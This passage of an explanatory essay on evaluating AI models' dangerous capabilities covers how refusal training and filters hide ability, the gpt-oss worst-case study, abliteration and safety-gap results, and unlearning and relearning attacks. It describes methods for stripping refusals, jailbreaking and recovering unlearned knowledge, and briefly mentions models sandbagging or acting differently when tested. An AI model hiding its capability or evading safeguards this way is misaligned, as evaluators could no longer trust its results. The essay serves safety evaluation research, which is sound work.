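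Within that limit, the experiment is safe whichever system is present, whereas reducing the gain to 0.3 would have made one of the possible systems unstable. If the response to r shows that b is 1.0, the engineer learns, without disconnecting the controller, that the plant would be unstable without it.

The calculation needs a list of possible systems that includes the true one. *Persistently Exciting Tube MPC* likewise assumes a known bound on its model's error. Lei, Siriya and colleagues instead derive the bound from data in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026). Their controller adds random probing of limited size, and the error in its estimates shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. The system then stays within its limits with high probability. But the first estimates come from an exploratory phase before this guarantee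 begins. For an unstable system, Lei and colleagues suggest collecting the data in short runs and resetting the system after each.

A system can also probe only when doing so is worth the risk. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that proposes informative manoeuvres, each with a backup plan that involves no exploration. It allows a manoeuvre only after checking that it is safe under the remaining uncertainty and that its cost fits a fixed budget. If no manoeuvre passes, the vehicle continues with its existing plan. The paper demonstrates this on a quadrotor with unknown air drag and a racing car with unknown tyre grip.

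A system can also stay safe while its controller learns very little. In an example from *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026), a vehicle moving at nearly constant velocity stayed within its limits, but the controller's parameter estimates did not converge. In another example, a curved path around an obstacle provided enough variation for the estimates to converge.

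### Safety filters

Many robots now learn by trial and error, and their actions during training may be dangerous. A safety filter checks each action that the robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) proposes. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictive type, which calculates whether the robot could still reach a known safe state after the proposed action. If so, the filter allows the action unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action after which the robot could still reach a known safe state.

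*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not hold back a robot's learning, although some researchers expected it to because it prevents the robot from trying certain things. If the filter intervenes only when an action would make eventual failure impossible to rule out, and training starts from safe states, a policy trained and used with the filter can reach the same long-run performance as the best policy that is always safe. The paper also reports experiments with a simulated car, trained five times on each of two tasks. With a filter that simulated the consequences of each action, the car never hit a wall or pillar, and it finished with scores as good as or better than those of cars trained without a filter. On one task it also learned much faster, because it lost no time to crashes.

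But building the filters in these experiments required exploration. The benchmark doesn't give the car's equations of motion, so Oh and colleagues used a simulator to train the filter's backup policy and its estimate of which states are safe. The theorem assumes a perfect filter and doesn't show how to obtain one for a real machine whose limits nobody has explored.

A policy trained with a filter also may not learn to propose safe actions. Suppose the car's policy proposes driving into a wall and the filter brakes instead. The car receives the same reward and ends up in the same place as if the policy had proposed braking. In the setting of the theorem, then, training does not favor the safe proposal. Two policies can have identical records under the filter even though one of them would crash without the filter.

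In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) warn that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform badly without it. They propose a penalty that grows with the size of each correction, which encourages the policy to choose safe actions itself. *CBF-RL* (2025) combines filtering during training with a change to the reward, and a humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter. This is good evidence that policies can learn to stay within limits on their own, but *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the filter's formal guarantee applies only to filtered actions.

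An evaluator should therefore record the actions a policy proposes as well as those the filter lets through. The proposals are direct evidence of propensity but weaker evidence of capability, since nobody sees whether a blocked action would have worked. Likewise, when a classifier filters a language model's answers, an evaluator learns much more from reading the blocked answers than from seeing only that they were blocked.

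### What lies outside the safe region

An engineer who wants a good safe setting loses little by not knowing how deep the dip is, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs to know its depth. In the SafeOpt example, the certified points end near x = 0.9, where f is 0.1. With a slope of at most 2, the value at x = 1.5 could be anywhere from −1.1 to 1.3, so the evaluator can't tell from the safe measurements whether there is a serious hazard there.

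The engineer who probed the three systems did better because the same two numbers, a and b, determine how the plant behaves both inside and outside its limits. Small experiments in the safe region were therefore enough to predict the effect of a large deviation. That inference is sound only if the same equation holds in both regions, and a real plant may well behave differently when it overheats.

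Evaluators of language models have no such equation. They also lack an agreed measure of distance between two requests and a limit on how fast a model's behaviour can change with that distance. A model's answers to permitted chemistry questions may suggest what it could do with forbidden ones, but evaluators can't use those answers to calculate a bound on that ability. Safe exploration can still help evaluators gradually increase the difficulty of a test or a model's access to tools, and stop when results become worrying. However, they won't learn how capable the model is beyond that point.

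### Experimenting on a copy

The main way around the dilemma is to experiment on a copy or a simulation instead of the real system. The engineer can then choose each experiment purely for its information, because it won't disrupt the real system's operation. On an exact copy of the plant, the engineer could disconnect the controller and watch whether deviations die out or grow. Even if this broke the copy, the engineer would learn the answer without damaging the original plant.

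Roboticists commonly train a policy in simulation and then transfer it to hardware, according to Schoellig and colleagues. The simulator never matches the real robot completely, so engineers often vary its physics at random during training to get a policy that works under a range of conditions. Schoellig and colleagues caution that this corrects for only part of the mismatch, and that the resulting loss of performance is hard to predict.

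The difficulty is more basic for a chemical plant. Nobody can cheaply duplicate a working plant or restore it after an explosion, and a simulator needs a model of the plant, which the engineer lacks. Records of operation at k = 1 fit all three systems, so someone building a simulator from them could choose any of the three. Disconnecting the simulated controller would then show only the consequences of that choice.

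This method suits AI models much better. A developer can copy a model's weights exactly without understanding how the model works, so the copy contains the unknown abilities that a simulation would leave out. Resetting the copy is just as easy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* notes that one family of provably safe learning methods relies on someone resetting the system by hand at every time step, which is hardly practical for most machines. But a language model can start each trial from the same weights with an empty conversation, so evaluators can run thousands of trials without changing the model that the public uses. They can also remove restrictions from the test copy while keeping them on the deployed one.

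The argument assumes that the copy is faithful. An unaltered copy of the weights is, but evaluators usually have to modify it to get past refusals, and the modified copy may no longer represent the original. Evaluators also have to imitate the users, computer networks and opportunities that the deployed model will meet. Unlike a reactor, a language model may respond to signs that its situation is artificial, so its behaviour in a test may differ from its behaviour in deployment.

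The argument also assumes that the experiment is contained. A simulated reactor can explode without hurting anyone, but a copy of a model that can break into computer networks is as dangerous as the original if it reaches a real network. Containment has failed in practice. Evaluators can reduce that risk by isolating the copy more strictly, but this makes the test less realistic.

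## How much does refusal training hide?

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 dangerous tasks. The model refuses 80, attempts the other 20 and solves 12. Its success rate is 12 per cent if refusals count as failures, but 60 per cent (with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 39 to 81 per cent) if only attempts count. The lower figure describes the model as the public would encounter it, while the higher one describes how it performs when it attempts a task. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) draws this distinction for tests of persuasiveness.

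Neither figure is the model's capability on all 100 tasks. Let s be the success rate with refusals counted as failures, r the share of tasks that the model refuses, and q the share of those refused tasks that it would have solved if it had tried. Then

capability = s + r × q.

The refusals hide the product r × q. In the example, s is 0.12 and r is 0.8, but the records contain no information about q, so the capability could be anywhere from 12 per cent (if q is 0) to 92 per cent (if q is 1). The figure of 60 per cent is right only if the model would have done as well on the tasks it refused as on those it attempted. If it would have solved 30 per cent of the refused tasks, its capability is 36 per cent.

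As with the control engineer's records, a longer test of the same kind doesn't narrow the range of possible capability. With 10,000 tasks and the same proportions, the interval around 60 per cent narrows to about 58 to 62, but the capability could still be anywhere from 12 to 92 per cent.

Evaluators usually have good reason to doubt that the refused tasks resemble the others. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous genetic designs, models had to judge 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. Dropping the refusals leaves 29 stand-ins and 82 harmless sequences, so the test no longer has the even split that the researchers designed.

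The problem also affects ordinary scientific benchmarks. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 203 life-science tasks from three stages of research: checking data, verifying analyses and generating hypotheses. Claude Fable 5 scored 76.1 out of 100 at the last stage, above the best ranked model's 72.8, but because of refusals its score covered only 9 per cent of that stage's tasks. If the score were a plain average over tasks, Fable's score on the full set could be anything from about 7 to 98. Huang and colleagues left Fable out of their ranking. They also filled its gaps with Claude Opus 5's results, which gave an overall score of 74.9. That is a fair estimate of what a user would get from a service that passes refused tasks to Opus, but it doesn't measure what Fable can do.

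Researchers have no common rule for scoring refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refused runs as failures on a benchmark of hacking challenges. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) leaves refused runs out of the pass rate in its tests of biological research tasks. A reader can't compare two such scores without knowing the rule and the number of refusals for each.

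### Open refusals and quiet failures

An open refusal leaves a visible gap in the data. The evaluator in the example knows that 80 results are missing and can report the range from 12 to 92 per cent.

Suppose the model gives weak answers to those 80 tasks instead of refusing them, either because it is sandbagging (a later section covers the experiments on this) or because some restriction degrades its output without notice. The records show 100 attempts and 12 successes. The usual calculation gives 12 per cent, with an interval of about 6 to 18, although the model's capability might be 60 per cent. Refusals would have shown the evaluator that evidence was missing, but the weak answers look like valid results. In the formula, r appears to be zero, so the evaluator sees no reason to worry about q. Further testing makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong number.

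Even open refusals are useful only if evaluators count them and know their source. For current commercial models, most refusals come from classifiers, not refusal training. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and software on routine biology tasks adapted from published research. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40 per cent of the runs, and the model itself declined in only 4 per cent. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, four Claude models refused between 41 and 80 per cent of the items. Anthropic gave a restriction on cyber content as the reason for more than 99 per cent of these refusals.

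The filter also hides how often the model would have refused the blocked requests. GPT-5.5 declined about one in fifteen of the requests that reached it, but the blocked ones were probably more alarming. To measure the effect of refusal training alone, researchers need to test the model without the filter and compare it with a version that doesn't refuse.

### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI made such a comparison before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Anyone can download and alter the model's weights, so OpenAI can't put a filter in front of every copy or withdraw the model later. The model's refusals protect the public only until someone removes them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise the practice, in earlier open-weight releases, of estimating harm from how often the released version refuses.

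OpenAI tested the larger gpt-oss model in several forms. The released model kept its refusal training. To make the anti-refusal model, OpenAI added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI also trained two maximised models to be as capable as possible, one in biology and one in cybersecurity. This was meant to imitate an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

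The biology study used four main tests. The expert baselines in the table come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | What the model has to do | Refusals by the released model | Expert baseline | Maximised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Practically always | About 20% | Above baseline |
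| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | Not substantial | 80% | Below baseline |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | Not substantial | 54% | Below baseline |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Not substantial | 36.4% | Below baseline |

On the Gryphon test, the released model scored 0.0 because it refused, while the maximised model exceeded the expert baseline. In the formula, s was 0 and r was close to 1, so the released model's score was compatible with any level of capability. An evaluator who treated the zero as a measure of capability would have ranked the model below every expert, even though it could outscore experts.

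The other three tests contain little that a refusal-trained model would decline. They are proxy tasks, which test skills an attacker would need but don't mention an attack. The released model attempted them, and its scores needed no correction for refusals.

The rise on the Gryphon test reflects more than the removal of refusals, because the maximised model had also learned from expert biological data and had more practice than the released model in using a web browser. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and the browsing. OpenAI adds that every version of gpt-oss trained only to comply could assemble information across all five stages of creating a threat. Much of the ability was therefore present before the specialised training but hidden by refusals.

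Wallace and colleagues tested cybersecurity skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a program or decodes data to find hidden text. Refusals hid nothing here, because the released model never refused. The maximised model did slightly better on the professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. In five simulated network attacks, no version completed any of them unaided.

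That score is also zero, but it is much better evidence of inability than the zero on the Gryphon test. The models made real attempts, and the researchers could see from the records why they failed: the models wasted time on slow commands, mishandled their tools or abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI ran 30 trials per evaluation, and 30 failures in real attempts put the success rate for that set-up below about 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. An attacker could still benefit from repeated attempts. Extrapolating from their results, Wallace and colleagues estimate that a model allowed 367 tries at each professional-level challenge would solve 75 per cent of them.

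### What OpenAI concluded from it

To decide whether these abilities were dangerous, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" capability level. A model at the "High" level in biology could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3, because refusals would have lowered the ordinary version's scores and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. In cybersecurity, o3 refused only 0.7 per cent of the time, so OpenAI tested the ordinary version.

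The maximised biology model scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit knowledge test and lower on the other three. In OpenAI's model card, which reports on the release version instead of the near-final one in the study, o3 also leads on the tacit knowledge test. In cybersecurity, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, even after the extra training.

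SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks from AI, ran four further tests of biological knowledge. With web browsing, the maximised gpt-oss performed on average about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight competitor. SecureBio also did long-form design exercises and manual attacks on the model, and judged gpt-oss less reliable and less deep than o3 overall. OpenAI separately asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. One of the resulting changes was better reporting of how often the models refused.

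The rival open-weight models also refused some requests. On the Gryphon test, the researchers got past these refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusal training, and by discarding refused answers and asking again. They didn't retrain the rivals, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. That strengthens OpenAI's case that gpt-oss added little to what was already available, but it also means the comparison doesn't measure how dangerous the rivals were.

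Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why even the maximised models may not have shown everything gpt-oss could do. The training datasets were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolding was simple, and other researchers had got better results with systems that divide a task among several agents. More training on biological documents, which OpenAI had partly filtered out, might have added knowledge. Some of the confidence intervals were several points wide. The model card describes the cyber results as likely lower bounds. The study therefore shows that refusals hid substantial ability on one test, but its figures for the maximised models aren't upper bounds on capability.

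### How the gap changes with model size

The gpt-oss study covers a single model, so it can't show whether refusals hide more in larger ones. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, measured this for eleven models from two families. Meta's Llama-3 models range from 1 to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion. The researchers removed refusals by fine-tuning and, where they could, by editing the weights directly.

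They measured knowledge and willingness separately. They tested knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves. They took the one of the four answers to which the model assigned the highest probability, even if the model would otherwise have refused. To test willingness, they wrote openly harmful questions, 283 of them about biological weapons, and had an automatic judge decide whether each reply complied. They then multiplied accuracy by compliance to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is this estimate after refusals are removed minus the estimate before.

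The table gives the biology results for fine-tuning on harmful examples. The gaps follow from the published accuracy and compliance rates.

| Model | Accuracy before | Compliance before | Compliance after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
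| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.51 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with scale. The smallest and largest models in both families support this, but the gap does not grow steadily between them. Llama 3.1 70B has about the same gap as the 1-billion-parameter model because it complied with 39 per cent of the harmful questions before it was modified. The researchers left it out of their graphs, saying that it overlaps with Llama 3.3 70B, but its gap is 0.34 and that of Llama 3.3 70B is 0.49.

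The gap also grows for different reasons in the two families. The smallest Qwen models complied with about three quarters of the harmful questions from the start, so removing refusals could uncover little, and fine-tuning made the smallest one less compliant. The larger Qwen models refused much more. Most of the Llama models, whatever their size, refused nearly everything, and the gap grew because the larger ones knew more and complied more readily after fine-tuning.

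That last factor depends partly on the method of removal. When the researchers edited the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model instead of fine-tuning it, compliance rose to 98 per cent and the gap grew from 0.53 to 0.73. They couldn't produce a good edited version of the 405-billion-parameter model. A measured gap therefore shows how much one method uncovered, and a better method may uncover more.

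Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy. The largest Llama model scored 0.85 before and after. An evaluator could therefore have measured its multiple-choice accuracy on the released version, but would have learned almost nothing by asking that version open questions about weapons. So the safety gap mostly measures a change in willingness, weighted by knowledge. It would equal the hidden capability only if models could answer harmful open questions as well as harmless multiple-choice ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that models may be worse at the open questions, in which case the gap overstates the hidden capability. Guessing also inflates the gap, since a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the multiple-choice answers right.

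The paper lists further limits. It covers two model families, both from 2024, with fairly simple safeguards. Fine-tuning also damaged the models somewhat, typically lowering their scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 points. This raises the question of whether a model without refusals is still the same system.

### Newer measurements

Research in 2026 has mostly concerned computer security, and the results range from nearly total masking to none. *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of masking. Three sizes of a coding model were asked to rewrite safe programs so that they contained a well-known security flaw. The 14-billion-parameter model refused every request, but with its refusals removed, it succeeded 88 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the set of programs. The 3-billion-parameter model refused almost nothing and, after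 the same treatment, succeeded only 25 to 48 per cent of the time. Counting refusals as failures would therefore have ranked the most capable of the three models last.

The 7-billion-parameter model refused 73 per cent of the requests based on one set of programs and 5 per cent of those based on another, though the requested flaw was the same. Without refusals, it succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on both sets. Refusals would therefore have hidden much of its ability on the first set and very little on the second.

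Carleo and colleagues asked for the flaw by name, but refusals seem to matter much less when agents are told to find flaws in a program using tools. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, compared four models with versions that other people had altered to refuse less. On 30 small security tasks, Google's Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 0.7 per cent of its runs and the altered version in 14.0 per cent. The researchers found no refusals in either version's records, and the altered version was also better at ordinary programming, so its advantage may have nothing to do with safety training. In another pair, the original succeeded more often, in 5.3 per cent of runs against 2.0, and an altered Llama model couldn't operate the tools properly.

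The most careful and most recent comparison is *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026), which tested models from DeepSeek and GLM against versions edited to suppress refusals, usually called "abliterated" models. It used two benchmarks. In CVE-Bench, the agent has to exploit known flaws in web applications, and in CyberGym, it has to produce an input that crashes a vulnerable program.

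| Model and benchmark | Tasks | Solved by original | Solved by abliterated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, CVE-Bench | 78 | 17 | 14 |
| DeepSeek, CyberGym | 120 | 17 | 19 |
| GLM, CVE-Bench | 78 | 23 | 23 |
| GLM, CyberGym | 120 | 22 | 36 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, and it would not be if a single task had come out differently. It also reversed when the same 120 tasks were run through commercial services with different agent software. There, the original GLM model solved 69 tasks and a version with fewer refusals solved 56. Either version may have differed from the one in the first experiment, so the reversal doesn't refute the earlier result, but that result isn't a reliable measure of how much refusals hide.

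Zabihi and Pelaseyed also looked for refusals in the 41 cases across their comparisons where the original model failed a task that the abliterated version solved. They found none, and in nearly all of the cases the original either ran out of steps or left no record of having finished. An AI model did the check by reading excerpts, so it may have missed some refusals. Adding a statement that the work was authorised raised the original DeepSeek model's CVE-Bench score from 17 to 24 and slightly lowered GLM's, but neither change was statistically clear.

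*Beyond Refusal* (2026) also found small differences when it asked models to point to the vulnerable line in a piece of code. A Gemma model's first choice was right 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 10.1 per cent for its abliterated version. For a Qwen model, the figures were 4.1 and 7.0 per cent. Both models did poorly at the task with or without refusals.

### When masking is large

Refusals hide a lot only if r and q are both large, meaning the model refuses many of the tasks and is able to do the ones it refuses. Both conditions held for the Gryphon questions and the 14-billion-parameter coding model, where the requests openly described something harmful and the model was good at it. Masking was negligible on the gpt-oss cyber tests because the model didn't refuse. It would also be small for a model that refused everything but couldn't have done the tasks anyway.

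More capable models can have a larger q, so the same refusal rate may hide more in each new generation. A high refusal rate also doesn't mean that a model lacks capability. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biological risks, found that models that refused some requests were on average better at generating valid biological sequences than those that refused few. Excluding the models that refused nearly everything, models with higher refusal rates tended to produce more harmful output, probably because the more capable ones produced it whenever they complied.

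Evaluators can keep r low by using harmless proxy tasks, as OpenAI did in three of its four main biology tests, but they then have to justify the proxy. When they need to ask the dangerous question directly, the released version of a model well trained to refuse may give them almost no evidence about its capability.

Evaluators don't always need to know what share of the refused tasks a model could have solved. Suppose a company's threshold for concern is a success rate of 50 per cent, and a model solves 12 of 100 tasks and refuses 20. Even if it could have solved all 20, it would have reached only 32 per cent, so the refusals can't change the result of the test. If it had refused 80, the maximum would be 92 per cent, and the company couldn't rule out that the model was over the threshold until someone got it to attempt the refused tasks. This check works only if the model really tried the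 tasks it failed.

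## Which restrictions remove a danger, and which only hide it?

If a restriction destroyed a dangerous ability instead of hiding it, q (the share of refused tasks that the model could have done) would be zero, and the evaluator would lose nothing. Refusal training didn't destroy the ability in gpt-oss, since retraining brought it back, but other restrictions might. Developers can try to delete knowledge from a finished model, keep it out of the training data, or penalise signs of bad behaviour in what a model writes.

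The test for all of these restrictions is whether the behaviour returns after light retraining or continues out of sight. If very little retraining restores an ability, the restriction probably never removed it. A model that stops mentioning a bad behaviour may also still engage in it.

### Deleting knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning is further training that tries to delete chosen knowledge from a model and leave the rest alone. Ordinary training lowers the loss L, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. A common unlearning method, gradient difference, instead minimises

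−L(forget) + α·L(retain),

which makes the model worse at predicting the texts it should forget while keeping it good at the others. The number α sets the balance. Another method, RMU, works on the activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. It pushes them in a random direction when the text concerns the forbidden subject and holds them steady otherwise.

Models do badly on questions about the subject after either treatment. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether the knowledge had gone or had only become harder to reach. Their definition starts from a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

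I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the true answer had been 1949, in other words, the final weights would have been no different, apart from the randomness of training.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with a relearning test. They made a model unlearn a set of facts unrelated to one another, retrained it on 628 of them and then asked about another 157. The 157 can't be inferred from the 628, so any correct answers beyond lucky guesses must come from knowledge still in the weights. They checked this with randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

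After the same retraining, versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had been unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers reached at least 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat, because it would score 25 per cent on its own. If the original model scored 65 per cent, complete removal would still leave a recovery rate of 25/65, or 38 per cent, and a rate of 88 per cent would mean that about four fifths of the score above guessing had come back. In one experiment, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material it was meant to preserve had fallen to 25 per cent, but retraining still restored high accuracy on the facts it was meant to remove.

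The result was different for the birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent, about what real removal would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. Researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just taught a model may therefore overestimate how well it works on dangerous knowledge from the original training.

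*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that a model can retain a fact even after unlearning has strongly suppressed the sentence it would normally use to state it. The researchers asked an unlearned model for the name of a fictitious author born in Kuwait City on a given date. When they supplied the usual reply up to the word "is", the model completed such answers with the right name about 90 per cent of the time.

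### What a relearning test can miss

Newer tests mostly agree that unlearning suppresses knowledge, but they also show that relearning tests can easily mislead. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained eleven unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much accuracy they regained on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The version unlearned with RMU gained 27 percentage points, and the one unlearned with an adaptive variant of RMU gained 30. Some other versions gained almost nothing. Unlearning had barely changed some of these, so there was nothing to recover, and had damaged others so badly that their general behaviour had collapsed.

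A small gain is therefore reassuring only if the model's score had first fallen and its unrelated abilities had survived. An evaluator who reports only the gain could mistake a broken or unchanged model for a safe one.

Whether retraining restores unlearned knowledge can also depend on the material used. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities. Another attack, which removed certain directions from the model's activations, raised its biology score to 64.7 per cent, compared with 64.4 before unlearning. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of samples related to the forgotten subject brought the knowledge back, but unrelated samples did not. The experiments used different variants of unlearning, so both results may be right. An evaluator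 who had tried only unrelated text on the models in *Beyond Forgetting* would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Retraining a model on the forgotten fact itself is too strong a test, because it teaches the model the answer. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that researchers had edited out of a model returned after one to three training steps on that secret, depending on which part of the model they had edited. This speed would be strong evidence that the secret had survived the edit only if a model that had never seen it took longer to learn it. The paper has better evidence from a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, which still detected the secret with a perfect score after the edit.

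*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) makes the most optimistic case. Immunisation tries to make a model hard to retrain on a chosen subject. Researchers see models recover hazardous biological knowledge after standard unlearning, but immunisation prevented this in tests on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. If it also works against other attacks, it could be a useful protection for open-weight models.

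A model that resists retraining may still have dangerous knowledge, though. Deeb and Roger needed a long search through training settings to defeat RepNoise, an earlier method of this type, but they eventually reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. A model that has dangerous knowledge and resists retraining would pass a quick relearning test, and the evaluator would have no sign that anything was wrong.

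### Matching outputs, different contents

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues show that a model's answers can't establish whether a restriction has removed a danger or only hidden it, however many answers an evaluator collects. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second one, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two student models to reproduce the oracle's outputs on text in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students came to match the oracle almost perfectly, so both appeared equally unable to handle Korean.

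Lee and colleagues then retrained all three on Korean. The student that started from the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the other learned about as slowly as the oracle. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, gave the same result. The two students are like the plants that nobody could tell apart under the controller u = −y.

The second student also suggests a way to remove an ability. A developer can first suppress it with ordinary unlearning and then train a fresh network to imitate the result, a process known as distillation. The fresh network learns what the old one does and doesn't inherit what it could have done. This costs about as much as training a new model, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

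θ(new) = (1 − α)·θ + α·β·N.

Here θ stands for the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise, and α now sets how much of the old network to destroy. Imitation then repairs the damage. A larger α made the removal more robust, but the repair required more computing. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing.

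These experiments used models with about 100 million parameters. On a 2-billion-parameter model with knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the method still slowed relearning, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by nearly 5 per cent. Some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they did too little distillation here, with a training set only 0.015 per cent the size of the original.

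### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid the problem of deletion by removing dangerous text before training begins, as OpenAI did in part for gpt-oss. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by comparing 6.9-billion-parameter models of identical design trained on filtered and unfiltered data. The filters used a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers on subjects close to biological weapons. The strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. The weak filter differed only in the final stage, where a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering increased the computation required by less than 1 per cent.

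O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the test that Dombrowski and colleagues used for the safety gap. A model can score 46 per cent on its biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each possible answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options.

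| Training data | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Random guessing gives a score of 25 per cent on both biology tests. The filtered models did no better than that when the answer options were hidden, but scored about 10 points above chance when they were shown. Those extra points could come from residual knowledge or from shortcuts in the multiple-choice format that the researchers hadn't removed.

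O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of papers about the forbidden subjects. The filtered models resisted this retraining far better than unfiltered models with safeguards added after training. Earlier such safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Even a model with no forbidden knowledge to recover could be expected to improve somewhat, since the papers taught the subject.

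A second experiment gives clearer evidence that filtering removes hazardous knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, which teaches little about dangerous viruses, so any hazardous knowledge that appeared afterwards must mostly have been there before. The filtered models didn't improve on the hazardous questions. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations when it reads harmful text, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning.

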